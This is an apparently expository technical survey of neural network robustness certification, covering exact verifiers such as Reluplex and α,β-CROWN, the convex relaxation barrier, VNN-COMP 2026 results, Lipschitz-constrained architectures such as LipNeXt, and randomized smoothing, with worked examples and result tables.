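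Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Each network has 300 ReLUs and therefore about 2 × 10⁹⁰ conceivable patterns of active units, but Reluplex handled most of the ReLUs without splitting them into active and inactive cases. It proved, for example, that the system always reports no conflict when the other aircraft is far enough away. Earlier specialized tools had handled only networks with about 10 to 20 hidden units.

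Mixed-integer programming, the method behind LipMIP, describes the same choices with an on/off variable d for each unit:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u · d, and y ≤ z − l(1 − d).

These inequalities give y = z when d = 1 and y = 0 when d = 0. Letting d take any value between 0 and 1 gives exactly the triangle relaxation. A solver can therefore start with the relaxation and fix the variables one at a time. Salman and colleagues report that exact verification is fast for networks trained to be easy to verify, and much slower for ordinarily trained networks of the same kind.

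Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether some input in a given region produces an output that meets given linear conditions. Checking a proposed input is easy, but finding one can be as hard as solving a Boolean satisfiability problem.

One ReLU can check a logical condition such as "a or b or c". Let a, b and c be 0 for false and 1 for true. Then ReLU(1 − a − b − c) is 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. If the condition contains "not a", 1 − a replaces a. A network that outputs 1 minus the sum of these terms reaches 1 only if every condition holds. If extra units exclude values between 0 and 1, a complete verifier for such networks could solve 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem.

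Computing the Lipschitz constant is hard for similar reasons, and both hardness theorems concern the worst case. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that four verifiers solved all 100 networks built in this way from random logic formulas with up to 100 variables each.

### The convex relaxation barrier

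For several years, researchers worked on better ways to calculate bounds from relaxations like the triangle. Salman and colleagues proved that this work has a limit. No method that relaxes each layer's activation functions separately can give tighter bounds than the best such relaxation, which for ReLU is the triangle. Methods that solve the dual problem, an equivalent formulation of the optimization, have the same limit.

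They then solved the best relaxation exactly for a range of MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, which took more than 22 CPU-years. Most of that time went into finding tight values of l and u, because every hidden unit needs its own optimization problems. The certified radii were only slightly larger than those from a much faster method by Wong and Kolter. The smallest adversarial changes that PGD found were 1.5 to 5 times as large as the certified radii.

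Part of that gap could come from the attack, which may overestimate the distance to the boundary. But where exact answers from mixed-integer programming were available, Salman and colleagues also compared them with the share of test images each method could certify. The best relaxation did not significantly close that gap either, so much of it comes from the relaxation itself.

The two-input network shows how a verifier can get past this barrier. With radius 1, the triangle allows y₁ + y₂ to reach 3, which would happen at (1, 0) if both outputs were 1.5. The real sum never exceeds 2. A multi-neuron relaxation adds an inequality about both units together, such as

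y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1 + x₁,

which holds everywhere in the ball and limits the sum to 2. The score is then at least 0.5, which proves stability.

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) tightens the relaxation without combining units. The triangle bounds a unit's output using only its total input z, ignoring the separate values that make up this total. In the example, x₁ is at most 1, so ReLU(x₁ + x₂) can't exceed 1 + x₂, and ReLU(x₁ − x₂) can't exceed 1 − x₂. Adding these inequalities again limits the sum to 2. The paper reports that a fast algorithm based on this idea outperforms the best possible algorithm that uses only triangles.

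The barrier therefore applies to the triangle relaxation and weaker ones, but not to every relaxation of a single unit. It also does not apply to verifiers that split the problem into cases.

### Branch and bound

A branch-and-bound verifier first runs a fast relaxation. If that doesn't give a proof, it picks a ReLU that could be active or inactive, splits the problem into those two cases, and runs the relaxation again on each. It stops splitting a case once that case is proved, and ends the whole search if it finds a counterexample.

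For the two-input network, three cases are enough.

- If the first unit is inactive, y₁ is 0 and y₂ is at most 2, so the score is at least 0.5.
- If both units are active, the score is 2.5 − 2x₁, which is at least 0.5.
- If only the first is active, the score is 2.5 − x₁ − x₂, which is also at least 0.5.

Each split also restricts the inputs, and a fast verifier must account for this. Suppose the score is |x| + 0.1 and x is between −1 and 1. In the case x ≥ 0, the network computes x + 0.1. Over the original ball, this expression falls to −0.9, but only at x = −1, which is outside the case.

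The verifier α,β-CROWN deals with this by subtracting βx, where β is an adjustable non-negative number. When x ≥ 0, subtracting βx cannot raise the expression, so any lower bound on x + 0.1 − βx is also a lower bound on the score. With β = 1, x + 0.1 − βx equals 0.1 for every x, so the score is positive in this case.

In a real network, α,β-CROWN adjusts these multipliers and the slopes of the lower lines by gradient ascent, and processes many cases at once on a graphics card. It can also add cutting planes, which are inequalities that remove impossible combinations of unit values, like the multi-neuron inequality above. For smaller networks, it can use mixed-integer programming instead.

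### Results from the 2026 competition

Researchers have compared their verifiers at VNN-COMP every year since 2020. Each test case consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Many properties require a classification to be stable, but others require, for example, that a controller's output stay within set limits. A result of "falsified" means that the verifier found an input that violates the property.

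The regular track in 2026 had 3,373 cases and 467 networks. α,β-CROWN, from a team led by the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, came first.

| α,β-CROWN's answer | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | 1,982 | 58.8% |
| Falsified | 1,182 | 35.0% |
| Undecided | 208 | 6.2% |
| Wrong | 1 | 0.03% |

These shares depend on which cases the organizers included. Almost a third of the cases involve sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters, and α,β-CROWN solved all of those. The table below gives its results for some individual benchmarks.

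| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Proved | Falsified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs, binary weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

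Verifying the ACAS Xu networks has become much faster. In the original experiments, checking some properties took days, and other checks never finished. In 2026, three verifiers solved all 186 cases with a limit of about two minutes per case.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that α,β-CROWN proved 1,493 cases and falsified 1,082. The 2026 track had more benchmarks, so the increase since 2025 does not by itself measure progress.

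SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, shows what branching adds because it runs PGD and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting any units. It falsified 1,007 cases, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but proved only 544, 27% as many. The comparison is somewhat unfair to SuperSimple because some benchmark designers had removed cases that CROWN could easily prove.

PGD did much worse on SoundnessBench, whose counterexamples were deliberately placed where gradient attacks are unlikely to find them. SuperSimple found none, while α,β-CROWN found 45 in 60 cases. A verifier can thus find counterexamples that an ordinary attack misses.

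### Wrong answers

The organizers usually do not know the correct answer in advance. If two verifiers disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce an input that shows it. A false proof therefore counts as correct unless another verifier finds a counterexample.

The 2026 results include 955 wrong answers from Agate, 94 from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum, 14 from SuperSimple, 10 from ACT, 2 from SobolBox, and one each from CORA and α,β-CROWN. These counts include both false proofs and missing or invalid counterexamples. Agate's developer blames a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples. α,β-CROWN's only recorded error was on SoundnessBench, which its own team proposed.

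SobolBox makes a mistake similar to treating CLEVER's estimate as a bound. It samples inputs, searches for the highest and lowest outputs, and may declare a property proved if this range contains no violation. The true range may be wider, and SobolBox's developer acknowledges that such answers are unsound. In the 2025 competition, SobolBox had 55 wrong answers when the organizers accepted only exact counterexamples. It had 437 when they allowed an error of one millionth, because the looser rule accepted more counterexamples to its claimed proofs.

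Some of those counterexamples worked on one computer but not on another, because of rounding. For 2026, the organizers therefore ran every counterexample with fixed software and let it refute another verifier's proof only if it violated the property exactly.

Five entrants had no recorded errors. One of them, Vibecheck, came second overall, and its developers created it in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code. A lack of recorded errors does not prove that a verifier is sound, though it is reassuring. On the vision transformer benchmark, for example, ACT claimed to prove all 200 cases, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN, and nobody refuted any of ACT's claims. But the designers had removed the images for which PGD found an adversarial example, so Ladner and colleagues warn that the benchmark may fail to expose unsound verifiers. Since ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere, its result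 on this benchmark needs independent confirmation.

The organizers hope to eventually require verifiers to output proofs of stability that a separate program can check. These proofs could be very long, because branch and bound may involve an enormous number of cases.

### Which networks remain out of reach

The number of parameters does not reliably predict how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the small vision transformers, but α,β-CROWN proved all 18 VGG-16 cases and left 77 of the 200 transformer cases undecided. Some of the VGG-16 cases allow changes to only a single pixel. When a change has little effect inside the network, most ReLUs stay either on or off throughout the ball, so the verifier needs few splits.

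The difficulty of verification also depends on how many inputs can vary. The competition included networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and five verifiers solved all 32 of those cases. With so few inputs, a verifier can cut the input region into small pieces.

Whether a verifier succeeds can depend on how the network is written. The ReluSplitter benchmark rewrites networks to have more uncertain ReLUs while computing the same function. α,β-CROWN still solved all 120 cases, but PyRAT, which came third overall, solved only 94. An "unknown" may therefore reflect how the network is written rather than what it decides, just as the product bound grows when we chain absolute-value blocks.

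Even very small transformers remain difficult to verify when the whole image can change. The two in the competition have only two or three layers, classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and are tested with changes of just 1/255 per pixel value. Their designers also replaced the usual normalization with a simpler kind. All the networks in the competition are far smaller than modern language models. LLaMA-2-7B, for instance, has about 50 times as many parameters as VGG-16.

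The sentence classifiers do not close this gap. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the verifier examines only the small network that classifies those numbers. A proof covers every point in a box around the numbers for a sentence and its paraphrases, but it does not cover a new paraphrase whose numbers fall outside the box. A counterexample inside the box may not correspond to any sentence.

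Verification can be slow even for image classifiers trained to make it easier. The competition report describes six such networks, each with 10,000 test images and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 cases (5%). The table shows the results for two CIFAR-10 networks at an l-infinity radius of 2/255.

| Network | Correct without changes | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
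|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |

The standard network has the higher certified accuracy, but the wide network may be more robust. If every undecided image were stable, the true robust accuracy would be 72.62% for the standard network and 74.61% for the wide network.

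## Training networks whose bound is tight

A verifier can spend minutes on one image and still return "unknown". Another way to settle more cases is to train the network so that its product bound is close to its true Lipschitz constant. The bound only has to be tight for the network in use. Certifying an input then takes a single run of the network, because only the margin depends on the input.

Brau and colleagues compare two CIFAR-10 classifiers on the same photograph. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2, which falls to zero within an l2 distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network (one built so that its Lipschitz constant is at most 1) has a certified radius of about 0.24. The ordinary network's large margin gives little protection because its scores change so quickly with the input. A drop of 10.2 in the margin over a distance of 0.07 implies a Lipschitz constant of at least 103.

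### From penalties to margins

In 2017, Cisse and colleagues followed up the 2013 suggestion to penalize layer bounds with Parseval networks. For each weight matrix W, they add the penalty

(β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖²

to the training loss. Here I is the identity matrix, β sets the strength, and the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The penalty is zero exactly when every singular value of W is 1. Brau and colleagues show that, with the right step size, one gradient step on this penalty turns a singular value s into 1.5s − 0.5s³. Starting from 0.5, three steps give about 0.69, 0.87 and 0.98.

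Training alternates such steps with steps that improve the classification, which push the singular values away from 1 again. The matrices therefore end up only roughly orthogonal, and the small errors compound across layers. If each of twenty layers has norm 1.05 instead of 1, the product bound is 2.65.

A penalty on the norms also does not keep the margins large. The Lipschitz-margin training of Tsuzuku and colleagues puts the bound L and a target radius ε into the classification loss. The version given by Brau and colleagues subtracts √2 · L · ε from the correct class's score before calculating the cross-entropy. If the correct class scores 5 and the others score 2 and 1, then with L = 2 and ε = 0.5, the 5 becomes 3.59. The correct class stays ahead after the subtraction exactly when the input is certified at radius ε. Multiplying every score by ten also multiplies L, and therefore the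 subtracted amount, by ten, so rescaling the scores cannot produce a certificate.

GloRo ("globally robust"; Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) adds an extra class that means "not certified". Its score is the second-highest of the original scores plus √2 · L · ε. In the same example, the extra class scores 3.41, so the first class still has the highest score and the input is certified. At ε = 1.2 the extra class has the highest score, 5.39, and the input is not certified. The network can then train with ordinary cross-entropy on all the classes, including the extra one, and reducing L is one way to reduce the loss. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the product bound became tight under this incentive in one of the GloRo experiments.

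A later loss, EMMA, sets a separate target for each rival class based on how close that class is. The loss used to train BRONet, a 2025 network, puts less weight on images whose margin is already larger than necessary.

### What a small product bound rules out

In an early study, Huster and colleagues penalized the product bound while training MNIST networks with one hidden layer of 500 units. A moderate penalty increased the certified radii, but a stronger one reduced ordinary accuracy and eventually brought no further gain in certification. Results were similar on the training images, so the networks were failing to fit the data rather than to generalize. Adding layers helped only a little.

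Their explanation is the theorem that a ReLU network needs an l-infinity product bound of at least 2 to compute |x|. With a product bound of 1, the steepest symmetrical V such a network can compute is |x|/2. The absolute-value network's score would then have to be (|x| − 1)/2, which is 1 at x = 3 and certifies a radius of 1 there. The boundary is 2 away, so half the possible radius is lost whatever the weights.

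Their extension to l2 relied on a false inequality, but for one hidden layer a short argument gives the same limit. Far to the right, only units with positive input weights are active, and far to the left, only those with negative ones. Let a₊ and w₊ be the lengths of the first group's input and output weight vectors, and a₋ and w₋ those of the second group. The slope is at most a₊w₊ on the right and a₋w₋ on the left. If both weight matrices have norm at most 1, then a₊² + a₋² ≤ 1 and w₊² + w₋² ≤ 1, and therefore

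a₊w₊ + a₋w₋ ≤ 1.

The two sides of the V have to share a total slope of 1, because each ReLU is off on one side, where its weights contribute nothing.

Huster and colleagues blame the way the bound is calculated, not Lipschitz bounds in general. Like Petersen and Zech, they prove that if training inputs of different classes are always more than c apart, a score with a Lipschitz constant of 2/c can certify a radius of c/2. In l2 distance, 95% of the inputs are at least 4.06 from the nearest input of another class on MNIST, and 4.58 on CIFAR-10. So there are scores that certify 95% of the inputs at a radius of about 2.0 on MNIST and 2.3 on CIFAR-10, whereas papers usually report CIFAR-10 results at a radius of 0.14. The score they construct only memorizes the data, and they expect it to do poorly on new inputs.

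### Activations that preserve length

Anil, Lucas and Grosse answered the objection about |x| in 2019 by replacing ReLU with GroupSort, which divides a layer's values into small groups and sorts each group. With groups of two, (2, 5) becomes (5, 2). Sorting reorders the numbers without changing the vector's length, whereas ReLU can shorten the vector by setting negative entries to zero.

GroupSort computes |x| without any loss:

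1. The first layer turns x into (x, −x)/√2, which has the same length as x.
2. Sorting gives (|x|, −|x|)/√2.
3. The output layer subtracts the second entry from the first and divides by √2, which gives |x|.

Both matrices have norm 1, so the l2 product bound is 1. The score |x| − 1 then has a certified radius of 2 at x = 3, which equals the distance to the decision boundary.

Another solution keeps ReLU but adds the layer's input back to its output, as residual networks do. For example, the layer x + 2 · ReLU(−x) also equals |x|. Bounding the two terms separately gives a Lipschitz bound of 1 + 2 = 3. But the slope of ReLU(−x) is −1 or 0, so the slope of the sum is −1 or 1, and the layer's Lipschitz constant is 1. Several 1-Lipschitz designs, including the CPL and SLL layers, use a matrix version of this calculation.

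Anil and colleagues also proved that GroupSort networks with limited weight norms can approximate any single-output 1-Lipschitz function as closely as desired. Brau and colleagues caution that the proof uses l-infinity norms and does not carry over directly to l2. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb proved a similar theorem in 2025 for 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU. Brau and colleagues know of no such result for functions with several outputs, which most classifiers need.

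Béthune and colleagues proved in *Pay attention to your loss* that limiting the Lipschitz constant does not restrict which decisions a two-class classifier can make, as long as the classes do not touch. Accuracy falls when training also demands wide margins at inputs close to another class. The loss controls this trade-off. Prach and Lampert added a temperature to the Lipschitz-margin loss, a number that divides the scores before the softmax. According to Brau and colleagues, raising the temperature increases certified accuracy at large radii and reduces accuracy on unaltered images.

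### Orthogonal layers

A square matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW = I. Such a matrix preserves the length of every vector, because ‖Wx‖² = xᵀWᵀWx = ‖x‖². Rotations and reflections are examples.

An orthogonal matrix stretches every direction by a factor of exactly 1, which removes the misalignment between layers that makes product bounds loose. If the activation also preserves length, as GroupSort does, a small enough change to the input normally keeps its length through all these layers, so their product bound of 1 is exact.

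Kuang and colleagues prove a converse for networks without activations. Suppose several square matrices multiply to the identity, so the network returns its input and has a true constant of 1. The product bound is also 1 only if each matrix stretches all directions equally. If one layer multiplies only one coordinate by 10 and the next divides it by 10, the bound is 10.

Ordinary gradient steps do not keep a matrix orthogonal, so most designs let training adjust an unrestricted matrix θ and convert it. The Cayley map does this in two steps. It first forms A = θ − θᵀ, which is skew-symmetric, meaning that Aᵀ = −A. It then calculates

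Q = (I + A)(I − A)⁻¹.

Transposing the skew-symmetric matrix A only changes its sign, so QᵀQ = (I + A)⁻¹(I − A)(I + A)(I − A)⁻¹. The two middle factors commute, so the product is I. For example, if A has rows (0, −0.5) and (0.5, 0), then Q has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), a rotation by about 53 degrees.

Luo and colleagues note that the map never produces an orthogonal matrix with an eigenvalue of −1, meaning one that exactly reverses some nonzero vector. In the plane, this excludes the half-turn and all reflections, although large enough entries in A give rotations as close to the half-turn as desired.

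Trockman and Kolter extended the Cayley map to convolutions in 2021. A Fourier transform splits a convolution that wraps around the image edges into a separate matrix for each spatial frequency, and they apply the map to each matrix. Every layer then requires matrix inversions during training and Fourier transforms whenever it runs. Other designs use different conversions, such as the matrix exponential of A. AOL ("almost-orthogonal layers") rescales the columns of θ so that no singular value exceeds 1. The resulting matrices need not be orthogonal, but in experiments they are close to orthogonal by the end of training.

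### LipNeXt

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, train orthogonal matrices without any conversion. Each update multiplies the current matrix by exp(A), where A is a small skew-symmetric matrix calculated from the gradient. The exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix is orthogonal, and so is the product of two orthogonal matrices.

The exact exponential is slow to compute, so for the smallest updates they use only the first three terms of its series, I + A + A²/2. For a rotation by 0.035 radians (2 degrees), this approximation stretches vectors by only about two parts in ten million. To stop these errors from accumulating, they replace each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one at the end of every pass through the training data.

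LipNeXt also has no convolutions with learned filters. Hu and colleagues state that a convolution on a single channel, with wraparound at the edges, preserves all lengths only if its filter has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter can only shift the image and perhaps change its sign. Their printed proof treats an inequality as an equality, but the result is correct if the image is at least about twice as large as the filter. To preserve lengths, a filter must be perpendicular to every shifted copy of itself. If it had two or more nonzero entries, one could shift a copy until it overlapped the original only at their end entries, and the product of those entries would not be zero. On a row of three pixels, the copies overlap in more places, and the filter (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) is a counterexample.

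LipNeXt therefore moves information across the image by shifting a quarter of its channels by one position, split equally among four directions. Orthogonal matrices mix the channels before and after the shift. In a CIFAR-10 test, removing the shifts lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 85.0% to 62.2%, and shifting every channel lowered it to 79.0%. LipNeXt's activation function takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the others unchanged.

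These simple operations make large networks practical. On the same hardware, a LipNeXt with a billion parameters took 8.9 minutes per pass through ImageNet, while a BRONet with 86 million took 10.5. Part of the speed comes from bfloat16, a number format with only two or three significant digits. Brau and colleagues warn that whether the Lipschitz constant is valid then depends on the arithmetic of the whole training process. If each of 32 matrices had norm 1.001 instead of 1, the certified radii would be about 3% too large. Bounding the norms of the finished matrices, rather than assuming they are 1, would avoid this error.

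### Certified accuracy and its price

Hu and colleagues report the following CIFAR-10 results for networks trained without extra images. The last three columns give certified accuracy at three l2 radii, and all accuracies are percentages.

| Network | Parameters | No change | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 21 million | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 |
| AOL | 136 million | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
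| LiResNet | 83 million | 81.0 | 69.8 | 56.3 | 42.9 |
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |

These radii are small. A perturbation of length 36/255 (about 0.14), spread evenly over all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, changes each by only about two thirds of a brightness step.

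No network is best at every radius. AOL certifies the most images at 108/255 but classifies the fewest unaltered images correctly. Making LipNeXt four times larger raises its certified accuracy at the smallest radius and lowers it at the other two. Hu and colleagues attribute such losses to overfitting on a small dataset, and add artificial images from a diffusion model to the training set. With these, a LipNeXt of 512 million parameters reaches 92.7% on unaltered images and 81.7%, 68.6% and 55.8% at the three radii. A network of 68 million parameters, trained with BRONet's method and the same kind of extra data, reaches 87.2%, 78.3%, 67.4% and 54.5%. The larger network's lead is 5.5 points on unaltered images but only 1.3 at the largest radius.

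More training data helps, but with diminishing returns. Brau and colleagues cite Prach and Lampert's finding that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy, so each further gain of that size requires doubling the set again.

The next table covers harder datasets. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with smaller pictures and fewer classes.

| Dataset and l2 radius | Network | Parameters | No change | Certified |
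|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 36/255 | BRONet | 68 million | 54.3 | 40.2 |
| CIFAR-100, 36/255 | LipNeXt | 256 million | 57.4 | 44.1 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 36/255 | BRONet | 75 million | 41.2 | 29.0 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 36/255 | LipNeXt | 256 million | 45.5 | 35.0 |
| ImageNet, 36/255 | BRONet, extra images | 86 million | 52.3 | 40.7 |
| ImageNet, 36/255 | LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0 | 41.2 |
| ImageNet, 1 | LiResNet | 51 million | 18.8 | 14.2 |
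| ImageNet, 1 | LipNeXt | 2 billion | 41.0 | 22.4 |

Hu and colleagues describe their gain on ImageNet at 36/255 as 3%, but BRONet, trained with extra images, comes within half a point of LipNeXt while using less than a twentieth as many parameters. LipNeXt used no extra images, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of network size. The improvement over LiResNet is much clearer at radius 1, about 8 points. LipNeXt's ImageNet results come from a separate network for each radius, and the network for radius 1 is 16 points less accurate on unaltered images than the one for 36/255.

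Widening LipNeXt helped more than deepening it. On 400 ImageNet classes, making a 32-layer LipNeXt four times wider raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. At a fixed width, going from 32 to 128 layers raised it only from 26.2% to 26.8%.

The paper doesn't report accuracy under attack, so its only upper limit on true robust accuracy is the accuracy on unaltered images. For the larger CIFAR-10 network in the first table, true robust accuracy at radius 36/255 is between 73.2% and 85.0%. On ImageNet at radius 1, it is between 22.4% and 41.0%, so up to 18.6% of the images remain undecided even with a tight Lipschitz constant.

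### Training against interval bounds

Interval arithmetic can also guide training, and is more common for the l-infinity norm. For each training image, the program calculates the worst scores that interval arithmetic allows within the ball, then adjusts the weights to improve them. Interval bounds are very loose on ordinary networks, but this training finds networks on which they are much tighter.

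*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović et al., 2022) found that tighter relaxations, such as those behind CROWN, often train worse networks than looser ones do. One reason is that a tight bound can jump when the weights change slightly. For a ReLU with input z and output y, a common rule uses the lower bound y ≥ 0 if z ranges from −1 to 0.99, but y ≥ z if z ranges from −1 to 1.01. The gradient at the current weights doesn't account for this switch. Interval bounds change continuously, which makes them easier to optimize.

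Tighter bounds sometimes help. Huster and colleagues also trained MNIST networks with a bound that treats two layers together, as SeqLip does, and got better certificates than with the product bound. Along one line through the input space, the trained network's score changed slope more than the score of any ReLU network with an equally small product bound could. The network was therefore using the extra flexibility that the tighter bound allows, which supports their explanation of why the product bound performed poorly.

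The two kinds of certified training are hard to compare because they usually target different norms, but one pair of results is nearly comparable. An l2 ball of radius 108/255 around a CIFAR-10 image contains every change that alters each number in the image by at most 1.95/255. The best LipNeXt certifies 55.8% of test images at that l2 radius. The standard-width network from the verification competition, which was trained to be easy to verify, has a certified accuracy of 66.0% at 2/255 per number. LipNeXt's certified accuracy is about ten points lower, but its guarantee covers many additional changes and takes one run of the network, while the verifier had up to 1,000 seconds per image.

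### Making the product bound tight by training

Kuang and colleagues use the simplest method, penalizing the product bound, with an activation that suits it. Their network replaces each value z with the pair (cos z, sin z). The slopes of this pair are −sin z and cos z. Since sin² z + cos² z = 1, the pair always changes at the same rate as z, so a unit never stops responding to its input, as a ReLU can.

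The sine and cosine pair also makes biases inside the network unnecessary. The score sin(x) + sin(x + π) is zero for every x, but its product bound is 2 because the bound does not depend on the bias π. A trigonometric identity turns any such sum into A · cos x + B · sin x, which has no biases. Here A and B are both zero, so the product bound is zero too.

Rescaling can tighten the product bound of a ReLU network even after training. Dividing a hidden unit's input weights and bias by a positive number and multiplying its output weights by the same number doesn't change what the network computes, but it can change the product bound. For one small MNIST network, Kuang and colleagues reduced the bound from 26.8 to 21.9 this way in 31 seconds. ECLipsE, the layer-by-layer semidefinite method, reached 17.9 in almost five minutes. Rescaling therefore achieved more than half of ECLipsE's improvement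 over the plain product bound without a semidefinite program. Kuang and colleagues' own networks learn the rescaling factors during training.

Training minimizes the classification loss plus μ times the product bound. To bring the bound to a target, it periodically multiplies μ by the ratio of the current bound to the target. If the bound is 30 and the target is 20, for example, μ is multiplied by 1.5. On MNIST, with ten targets from 10 to 100, this method gave a lower training loss than four established designs (AOL, CPL, SLL and Sandwich) at the seven largest targets. CPL did best at the three smallest.

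An ordinary ReLU network trained with the same penalty did slightly better than Sandwich at the three loosest targets, but at the strictest target its loss was 7.5 times Sandwich's. This fits the objection of Huster and colleagues, because the product bound restricts a ReLU network most when the bound has to be small.

These experiments measure how well a network fits its training data under a given bound. All the methods reached test accuracies between 98.05% and 98.79%, so the differences in loss hardly affected ordinary accuracy. The main results do not include certified accuracy, which would show whether the better fit also gives larger certified radii on new images.

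### Classifiers that are already trained

In *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose protecting a classifier without retraining it, by rejecting suspicious inputs. As shown earlier, the margins of an image and of an adversarial example at distance d add up to at most √2 · L · d. Every adversarial example within ε of the image therefore has a margin of at most √2 · L · ε, so rejecting all inputs with margins that small catches every such example.

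When L is a valid bound, this rule is equivalent to GloRo's extra class because both accept only inputs with a certified radius above ε. The rule is useless when the bound is loose. With AlexNet's product bound of 793,000 and ε = 0.1, it would reject every image with a margin below about 112,000.

Zhang and colleagues therefore replace L with a local estimate. Their simpler detector runs PGD from the received image, within radius ε, and estimates L from how far the predicted class's lead falls. With this estimate, their rejection rule simplifies to rejecting the image if PGD changes its class. An adversarial example lies within ε of the original image, which the network puts in a different class. A perfect search starting from an adversarial example would therefore always find an input with a different class, but PGD can fail to find one.

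In tests on a standard CIFAR-10 classifier, Zhang and colleagues' detectors rejected every adversarial example. The researchers count 62% to 82% of these examples as formally certified. Whether an example counts depends on the margin of the original image and the distance between the original and altered images. A defender who has only the altered image cannot check this, and so cannot use these results to certify an image that arrives in use.

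The detectors may also reject many harmless images. They rejected only 3.6% of unaltered images with a Vision Transformer on ImageNet at ε = 0.1, but the more elaborate detector rejected 93.6% with the CIFAR-10 classifier at ε = 0.5. Adversarial training of the classifier reduced this to 32.2%, but the method was meant to avoid such retraining.

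## Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing produces a classifier with a known Lipschitz bound without restricting the network's weights or architecture. It repeatedly adds fresh random noise to the input and records which class the network predicts. The new classifier outputs the class the network is most likely to predict under this noise.

Lecuyer and colleagues proved the first guarantee for this procedure. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, then found the largest radius that the class probabilities alone can justify. They call the original network f the base classifier and define the smoothed classifier as

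g(x) = the class c with the highest probability that f(x + noise) = c.

The noise is Gaussian and independent in every coordinate, with standard deviation σ. If the top class has a probability of at least p, and p is above 1/2, then no change shorter than

σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

alters the smoothed classifier's decision. Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse function. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and the certified radius is about 1.16.

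For the absolute-value network at x = 3 with σ = 0.5, the noise must lower the input by 2, or four standard deviations, to change the network's answer. This happens with a probability of about 0.00003, so Φ⁻¹(p) is about 4 and the certified radius is 2, the same as the distance to the boundary. Smoothing depends only on the network's decisions, not on how steep its scores are, so it gives the same radius for the chain of twenty absolute-value blocks, whose product bound certifies only 0.000002.

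### Why a small change cannot reverse the vote

Moving the input by δ shifts the distribution of noisy inputs by δ. Suppose we know only that the top class has probability p before the move. For the proof, we find the base classifier for which the move would reduce that probability the most.

Moving the cloud makes points on the side toward δ more likely and points on the opposite side less likely. The worst base classifier therefore assigns the top class to everything on the opposite side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. For the top class to have probability p, that boundary must be σ · Φ⁻¹(p) away from x. After the move, the top class has probability

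Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ),

which stays above 1/2 exactly as long as ‖δ‖ is smaller than σ · Φ⁻¹(p). The table gives this worst case for σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99.

| Length of the change | Lowest possible probability of the top class |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.63 |
| 1.16 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 |

For a linear base classifier with two classes, smoothing changes no decisions and the certified radius equals the distance to the decision boundary. For other networks, a perturbation may change fewer votes than in the worst case, so their smoothed versions can be stable well beyond the certified radius.

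### The Lipschitz bound behind the radius

In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, Salman et al. (2019) derive the same radius from a Lipschitz bound. Let p(x) be the probability that the base classifier chooses a given class when we add noise to x. They prove that Φ⁻¹(p(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ for any base classifier.

A flat boundary is again the worst case. It gives p(x) its largest possible slope, φ(z)/σ, where z = Φ⁻¹(p(x)) and φ is the standard normal density. The slope of Φ⁻¹ at p(x) is 1/φ(z), so the slope of Φ⁻¹(p(x)) is at most 1/σ.

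With two classes, Φ⁻¹(p(x)) is a score that equals zero when the vote is tied. Dividing it by its Lipschitz bound, 1/σ, gives the certified radius σ · Φ⁻¹(p(x)). The same margin argument certifies any network with a small Lipschitz bound, except that here we set the bound by choosing σ.

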